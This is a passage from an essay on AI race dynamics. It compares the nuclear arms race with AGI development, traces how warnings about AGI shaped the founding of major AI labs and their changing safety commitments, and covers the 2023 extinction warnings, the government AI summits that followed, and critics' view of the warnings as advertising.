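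Nuclear winter is an unusually clear example of a warning that should encourage restraint, because it makes winning less valuable without making the rival look worse. Yet American officials did not give up any weapons because of it. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that the findings made deterrence more important, and with it the modernisation of American forces and Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Other scientists soon predicted a milder effect, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, said years later that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His statement is evidence that the idea reached the Soviet leadership, but leaders often give noble reasons for old decisions, so it may have influenced him less than he said.

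Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A year later in Reykjavik, they came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not limit work on his missile shield to the laboratory. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. A 1991 treaty then cut their long-range nuclear weapons.

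The dates suggest that fear was not enough to produce these agreements. The war scare and the first papers on nuclear winter came in 1983, but no agreement followed in 1984. Reagan had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, before either of them. The Soviet leadership then changed. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending that the Soviet economy could not sustain, and falling oil prices in 1986 made this more urgent. Unlike his predecessors, he was also willing to let foreigners inspect Soviet bases. In the summer of 1986, before any treaty required it, he allowed American scientists from a private environmental group to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site.

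Cost cannot explain everything either. Earlier Soviet leaders had kept building missiles through years of economic trouble, and a poorer country might have been more reluctant to give up its weapons. Fear probably mattered most in Reagan's case. He had long hated nuclear weapons and knew that nuclear war would be terrible, but he regarded the Soviet Union as an aggressor. After the events of 1983, he realized that its leaders might be afraid of him. This eased the security dilemma by changing how he thought they saw his actions.

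### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The lessons from this history that apply best to AI are about how people behave. Compton judged German progress by his own, and an AI developer who has just made a breakthrough may likewise assume that a competitor is close to the same one. The Air Force found a threat that justified its budget, and an AI company that wants government contracts or lighter rules would similarly benefit from a close race with China. Secrecy could also keep reassuring information from AI experts, as it did at RAND.

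Nuclear verification methods are harder to apply to AI. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, which is how the Americans discovered the Soviet test of 1949. A company can train a powerful AI model without any comparable signal, and even its developers may take months to learn what it can do. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut in half, but watching a model being deleted would not rule out other copies. Belfield suggests tracking talented researchers, government spending and the location and use of computers. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and are visible from space, so governments could probably count them, but it would be much harder to tell what the computers inside were doing.

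States owned nearly everything important in the nuclear race. When Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a class of missiles, their own militaries held the missiles, and no company lost a market. Private companies, by contrast, build most advanced AI and sell it to millions of customers. Belfield defined a sprint toward AGI as a project that costs 0.4% of American output a year, or about $84 billion, which matches the Manhattan Project's peak share. Technology companies now spend several times that amount on data centers each year, though no president decided to race. A government that wanted to slow AI development would have to restrain its own industry, reach an agreement abroad, and give up benefits that nuclear warheads never offered.

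The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AGI is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody fires it. A government could build thousands and still hope to be safe if it deterred its enemies and avoided accidents. People who fear losing control of AGI think that building it could be fatal even if nobody intends harm. If they are right, having more of it than a rival offers no protection, and the case for mutual restraint is stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. The closest nuclear parallel is the fear that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could settle that question by calculation before the test, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AGI.

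## How warnings about AGI helped found the companies that build it

Several founders of AI labs warned of AGI and then set out to build it, much as Leo Szilárd warned of the atomic bomb before working on it. Critics charge that the people who most feared AGI created the competition to build it. Emails, court exhibits and the founders' own statements show three motives, usually mixed together: fear that someone else would build AGI badly, hope of vast benefits, and ambition for money or status. The critics are right only if hope and ambition alone would have produced fewer labs, or labs that progressed more slowly.

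### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers admitted to working on AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

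Yudkowsky's institute held the conference where Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund then put about £1.4 million into DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested. So did Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

Fear of AGI doesn't seem to have been the main motive for founding DeepMind, though. Hassabis described the plan in utopian terms, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The founders also profited when Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, although they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Still, people who feared AGI gave DeepMind introductions and early money. The founders might have found other backers, but probably not quickly, since most investors then thought AGI was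 a fantasy.

### OpenAI

The sale put a leading AGI project inside one of the world's richest companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk.

That email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, contains all three motives. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would get "startup-like compensation".

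Altman's plan for the lab included both safety and being first from the beginning. He soon proposed that its mission be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to an email quoted by Tech Emails. According to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, he wanted five people to govern the lab, including Musk and himself, and a pay scheme that kept researchers' income separate from their work to avoid conflicts of interest. In October he suggested that he and Musk start a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releases, according to techyes.pages.dev's account of the trial exhibits.

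Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk eventually gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and other donors gave over $90 million. The new lab was competing for researchers before it had built anything. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits.

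Fear of a rival also turned the founders against each other. In 2016 Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). When Musk sought control of a planned for-profit company in 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that for the same reason Musk should not be able to become a dictator either. Money mattered as well. In a private journal entry that year, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

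In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so the remark is weaker evidence than the emails, which he wrote in private before he knew how OpenAI would turn out. But Yudkowsky had already complained in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had wrecked an early spirit of cooperation. Both men think the acceleration was real, though they disagree about whether it was good.

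### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and oversaw its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with seven others in 2021 because he thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an investigation by The Information, adds that he had long feared Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some of his employees joke about how much Altman preoccupies him.

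According to the same investigation, before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's team worried that the model might reach AGI, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. GPT-3 turned out to be far weaker than AGI.

Amodei also had hopes for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to find treatments for disease. By 2026 he had good reason to present his motives favorably, but the hope fits his earlier career.

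Profit is harder to judge as a motive. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue is above $60 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that critics think the company talks about safety to push out competitors. But nobody could have counted on such revenue when Anthropic was founded in 2021. The company also gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract because it wanted a written promise that the military would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This was a real sacrifice, but a small one relative to its revenue.

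Anthropic is the best example supporting the critics' charge. People worried about AI catastrophe founded it, and others with the same worry funded it. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led a round of $580 million the next year. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent supporter of effective altruism who was later convicted of fraud. Ordinary investors put in large sums only after ChatGPT showed that language models could make money.

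### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was not realistic. Altman had made the same argument in 2015, when the lab to worry about was Google rather than OpenAI. Musk also promised that xAI would help people understand the universe. Thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024) instead emphasises Musk's grievance that Altman got the chief executive's job Musk had wanted and then kept OpenAI's best models closed. The documents can't settle how far fear, rather than rivalry, led Musk to found xAI.

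Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped remove Altman, who returned within days. He then started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build superintelligence and nothing else, so that customers and product deadlines could not distract them from safety. They also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. By April 2025 investors had given them about $3 billion, although they had no product. In November 2025 Sutskever said that he might release something before superintelligence after all.

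OpenAI began as a response to Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence began as responses to OpenAI. None of the founders who left OpenAI managed to stop it, so each departure added a competitor. The founders' shared belief in the danger did not make them trust one another, and may have made them less trusting, because a person who thinks AGI could end the world will care a great deal about who controls it. These decisions fit well with Tan's saviour premium, the extra value of going first for players who think they are more careful than their rivals.

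### Attention hazard

Nick Bostrom described part of this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), before most of these labs existed. He defines an attention hazard as a risk that arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already known. For example, an enemy looking for ways to do harm has too many possibilities to examine, but if the defenders keep talking about viruses, the enemy learns that viruses are worth a closer look.

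A warning about AGI can make it attractive even to people who mean no harm. Anyone who explains that a machine could overpower humanity also explains that it could do nearly anything else, and an ambitious listener may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom recognized this risk in his own field, writing that efforts to study existential risk might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe they would help on balance. Three years later he published *Superintelligence*, a book of warnings that both Musk and Altman recommended.

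Bostrom's idea applies best to people who would otherwise have ignored AGI. It applies poorly to Google, which already wanted better AI for its own products, and to most investors. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). American companies must disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and the filing also showed investors Anthropic's revenue.

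Secrecy is a poor remedy, because attempts to hide an idea can make it more attractive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The decision made the model famous, and two graduate students published a copy within about six months. According to iFeng, Amodei started reviews of information hazards at OpenAI and kept much of his team's code private. Yet in 2020 he and his colleagues published a paper on GPT-3, which showed competitors that larger models kept improving. Bostrom had noted that showing something is possible can be enough to get others working on it.

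### The case for joining the competition

The founders' defenders can accept nearly all of this history and still reject the charge, arguing that the founders sped up AI development only a little and made it much more careful. Companies wanted advanced AI before anyone persuaded them that it was dangerous. University researchers made the image-recognition breakthrough that started the boom in 2012, Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and Google researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On this view, if everyone who feared AGI had stayed away, people who feared it less would have built it, with fewer colleagues to object. Governments would also have had less time to prepare if those who feared AGI had kept quiet.

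Amodei calls his version the "race to the top". He explained in November 2026 that he means proving that a lab can behave responsibly and then using market pressure to spread its practices, not racing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe kind. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. They can also copy Anthropic's published safety methods.

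He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses these admissions to argue against him. Anthropic leads by racing to superintelligence, so it draws other labs into that race as well as into the race to the top. If its best practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the higher standards don't make up for the faster race. And if a lab can raise standards from second place, it has less need to lead. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Another careful lab helps a great deal if careful engineering is enough, but if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of the care.

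Bostrom's 2011 paper suggests, as a compromise, that a country with the best military technology might do well to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Anthropic once came close to this. It had its Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

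Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine criticisms of Anthropic (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Some were about steps the company had taken to go faster, such as making deals for $500 billion of computing power and spending heavily to accelerate its own AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. They probably are, but the charge against Anthropic is that it became an ordinary competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing to mean that it would lose to its rivals without AI that improves AI.

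Safety policies are the best evidence that standards did spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises to introduce stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI did so that December and Google DeepMind the following May. Anthropic is judging its own success here, and the British government was asking labs for such policies at the same time. Anthropic therefore can't take all the credit, but it deserves some because its policy gave the others a model to copy.

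### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI took a different approach to the danger of a race, promising in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but would typically act once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

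In a race model, a lab that truly felt this way would have very low enmity, because it would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. If rivals believed the promise, they could be more careful. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough, and nobody else could enforce the clause. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was founded because its leaders distrusted Google, so it was unlikely to find many rivals that it thought deserved its help.

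In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. In April 2026 it published new principles that omit the clause, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes. OpenAI now promises "universal prosperity" instead, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports more emphasis on economic benefits than in 2018. OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That change is weak evidence about the race, because a company can rewrite its mission statement for many reasons.

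### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Changes to labs' safety policies are better evidence, because the labs have explained many of them. The labs did not cite competition for every change, and some changes did not weaken the policy.

| Date | Lab | What it did | Did it cite competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic | Kept its first Claude model for safety research, then released it | Yes: the public state of the art had nearly caught up |
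| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Said that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other labs adopted similar ones | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the group of insiders its security standard covers | No: it said they added little risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause on its own | Yes |
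| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed the general release of Mythos | No: it delayed despite them |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Added that it might pause in other cases too | No |

OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 change. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's. A rival's carelessness could still lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

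Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 matters most because its earlier promise was the strongest. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

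Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, though it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also argued from existential risk, saying that the world could be less safe if responsible developers fell behind. The belief that led Amodei to found a careful lab thus helped justify a weaker commitment, which let the lab keep going when it could not show that its models were safe.

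Anthropic also gives reasons other than competition for rewriting the policy. It says that its tests for dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results, that governments had moved slowly on safety, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help. It might have rewritten the policy even without competitors.

People disagree about how firm the original promise was. A member of Anthropic's staff, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replying to the LessWrong copy says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both accounts could be true, in which case the company got credit for a firm promise while reserving the right to drop key parts of it.

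The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it thinks its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all the leading competitors can contain the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, so the policy offers the least protection where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its leaders' judgment.

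### What would have happened without these labs

The founders' central claim, that someone else would have built AGI anyway, can't be proved from documents. The events around ChatGPT offer some evidence about timing. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it widely, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. Anthropic was also holding back its own chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about ten weeks of that release, Google's managers had declared an emergency and announced a competing product. OpenAI very probably made the public contest start earlier, even if the underlying research would have continued without the company.

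The effect on safety is harder to measure. In 2017, Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's preferences. It became a standard way to make models behave better, and it also helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Without safety-minded labs, the methods for controlling models might have been cruder and the market for AI smaller.

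The later labs depended partly on the earlier ones. Without DeepMind, Altman and Musk might have had no rival to answer when they founded OpenAI, and Amodei, Musk and Sutskever each started a competing lab after leaving OpenAI. If the charge is right, the early labs therefore bear more responsibility for the number of competitors. Someone who started another lab in 2024 could more truthfully say that the race would continue regardless.

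In June 2026 Anthropic argued that if a single company paused, it would mostly just let whoever kept going take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That may be true now, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic made little difference. A lab that pulls ahead shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, and pausing later doesn't undo either effect.

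## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the government summits that followed

For years, people who feared AGI mostly warned other researchers, founders and donors. In 2023 they reached heads of government within weeks. Politicians were already asking about AI when two public warnings were published, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March.

### A letter and a sentence

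The campaign began in March, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They used all three kinds of rhetoric to argue for slowing down. They described labs "locked in an out-of-control race", asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization, and promised a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the AI it already had.

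More than 30,000 people signed. They included Elon Musk, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Several researchers who study AI races also signed, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, and The Anh Han.

Critics asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system. It also guessed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to compete, so a joint commitment would free them to do it. This reasoning describes an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to pause if the others do.

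No lab agreed to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk was already setting up xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but did not present this as a response to the letter. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

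The second warning was a single sentence that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on May 30. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not.

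The three lab heads signed the May sentence, which committed them to no specific action, but none had signed the March letter, whose proposed pause would have stopped their largest training runs. They may have thought a pause was the wrong remedy, or been willing to endorse a warning only when doing so required no sacrifice. Anthropic released its next model in July. That month OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which it disbanded ten months later. Some signatories who did not run labs changed their work more. Hinton had left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio turned his research toward safety.

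### How the warnings reached Downing Street

Britain is the best case for tracing any effect of the warnings, because its government changed direction quickly and recorded its reasons. In March 2023 it published a plan for light regulation, titled "A pro-innovation approach". In November it hosted the world's first AI Safety Summit.

On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In a joint statement quoted by The Independent, they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked the visitors why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until six days later. Sunak may have heard about it early, or the two people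 may have confused this conversation with a later one. Either way, the joint statement shows that existential risk was on his agenda before the declaration was published.

The strongest evidence is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which Sunak gave that October, a week before the summit. He read out the extinction statement and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks". He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but one of Sunak's critics gave the same account of the timing. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament, said that everyone in Britain was "asleep at the wheel" before the March letter, and that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after it.

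ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) lists motives for hosting the summit besides concern about extinction. Sunak was deeply unpopular and faced an election, Britain wanted influence after leaving the EU, and his government hoped to attract AI companies. His technology envoy said Sunak chose existential risk as the topic partly to avoid repeating work by the G7 group of rich democracies. The warnings therefore explain the summit's subject better than they explain why Sunak wanted to host it.

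His speech also mixed fear with ambition. He promised nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer, predicted that AI could help deliver nuclear fusion and cancer vaccines, and boasted that Britain ranked third in the world for technology. He told his audience not to lose sleep over extinction and refused to "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write good laws for something they did not yet understand. Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and do nothing about it.

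Contrary to what critics of doomsday talk would predict, Sunak complained that companies had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He also invited China despite objections, saying that any serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

### What governments and companies agreed to

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough. Gill thought Sunak had withstood the controversy over China's attendance (*Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*). Sunak claimed that the summit would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

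That was a large claim for a non-binding declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test models before release, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that they gave few details. China was not part of that agreement. Shared alarm had led the United States and China to sign the same description of the danger, but neither had allowed the other to inspect anything.

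| Measure | Date | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| British deal with three labs | May 2023 | Nothing enforceable. The labs promised "early or priority access" to their models. |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Nothing enforceable. Countries promised to study the risks and meet again. |
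| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Nothing enforceable. Companies promised to publish safety policies and to halt models whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves. |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, or face fines. |

British officials soon learned that the first of these deals gave them little. They asked the labs for model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are a company's most valuable secret. The labs refused. TIME reports that the officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake, because they needed the companies' goodwill to test anything. The British institute still became the most advanced of its kind, with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three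 of them before launch. It often kept the results secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had fixed the problems it found.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the safety commitments, including China's Zhipu AI and the US companies OpenAI and Meta. The commitments are indirectly linked to the 2023 warnings, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety policies and the commitments mainly spread the practice to other companies. About a dozen companies had published policies by early 2025. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the Seoul text gave governments no power to object.

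The case that the extinction warnings led to government action is weaker in Washington and Brussels. President Joe Biden's executive order also covered discrimination, jobs and privacy, and one of his aides said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries. In London for the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris tried to widen the meaning of "existential threat" by arguing that an old man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm faces one.

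The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in 2021, before the extinction warnings, and ChatGPT itself later gave legislators a reason to add rules for large models. Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the law among the developments since. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, when most of the law was already written. The EU went on to pass the strictest rules. The British government passed no AI law, although it had put the warnings at the center of its policy.

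### The change of course in Paris

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the new American vice president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

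About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement did too little about national security, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of caution.

Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had always focused on security, although it had earlier invited grant applications on social harms. It kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so its work on catastrophic risk changed less than the new name suggests. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*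 (2025) describes a "sharp turn" in British policy, but one of Sunak's proposals survived it, an international panel chaired by Bengio that had published its first full report on AI risks just before the Paris summit.

Politicians still believed in AGI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that Altman had told Trump AGI would arrive during his presidency, and that Amodei expected AI to surpass humans at almost everything by 2030. Leaders were hearing more about the rewards of AGI while talking less about its dangers. In race models, that combination reduces safety unless the losers expect a share of the rewards.

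### Whether the warnings provoked the backlash

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the people who issued the warnings. He charged that money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism, had paid for a global campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. But the polling company Ipsos had found almost the same gap, 78% against 35%, in a survey published in January 2022, so the warnings of 2023 can't have caused the difference.

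A better argument is that the warnings led to proposals for costly rules, which provoked opposition. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes. Venture capitalists campaigned against it, OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that meetings with Biden administration officials about controlling AI helped persuade him to support Trump.

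Elections explain these policy changes better than the warnings do. In December 2023, Trump was already promising to cancel Biden's AI order, and Republicans complained in their 2024 platform that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", without mentioning extinction. If Harris had won, the order would probably have survived, although Americans would have heard the same warnings. European leaders heard them too, and the EU kept its AI law. In Britain, the Labour government elected in July 2024 badly wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, aims that had little to do with what Hinton or Bengio had said.

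Commercial optimism also changed the tone of once-worried people. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Sunak, who had taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, told a room of chief executives that speed of adoption was "everything". He was talking about businesses using AI, and he could still want its developers to be careful, but in 2023 he had said that a speech about AI's opportunities would be easy to give and that the right speech was one that warned of its risks.

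### The charge that warnings are advertising

Some critics think the warnings never restrained anyone, because they make AI look supremely powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that people who fear AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. On its account, warnings and promises alike convince investors that AI is worth buying and officials that China must not have it. Jon Lindsay makes a similar point in the Perry World House essay, adding that defense contractors profit from the same fears and that safety rules could protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. In Paris, Vance had raised the same suspicion about safety rules from the opposite political side.

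In a Noema essay about power, James O'Sullivan argues that by warning of catastrophe, the labs cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little oversight. Each can then point to a more careless rival, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He cites November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, only for staff and Microsoft to force his return within days. In his view, talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it threatened the business.

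The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the marketing of AI more broadly. She traces it to the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal. She argues that using one name for chess programs, protein models and chatbots lets sellers use the success of one to promote another. She also thinks the idea of AI helps companies that control data and computers gain power, and that governments reinforce this when they appeal to an arms race with China.

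Several of these critics also believe that AI is much weaker than its makers claim. Progress since they wrote has made that hard to defend, but the question of who gains from doomsday talk doesn't depend on it. The history AI Now recounts suggests that a spending race can start without such talk. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed to meet its own goals. It funded the program because it hoped for new weapons and feared Japanese dominance.

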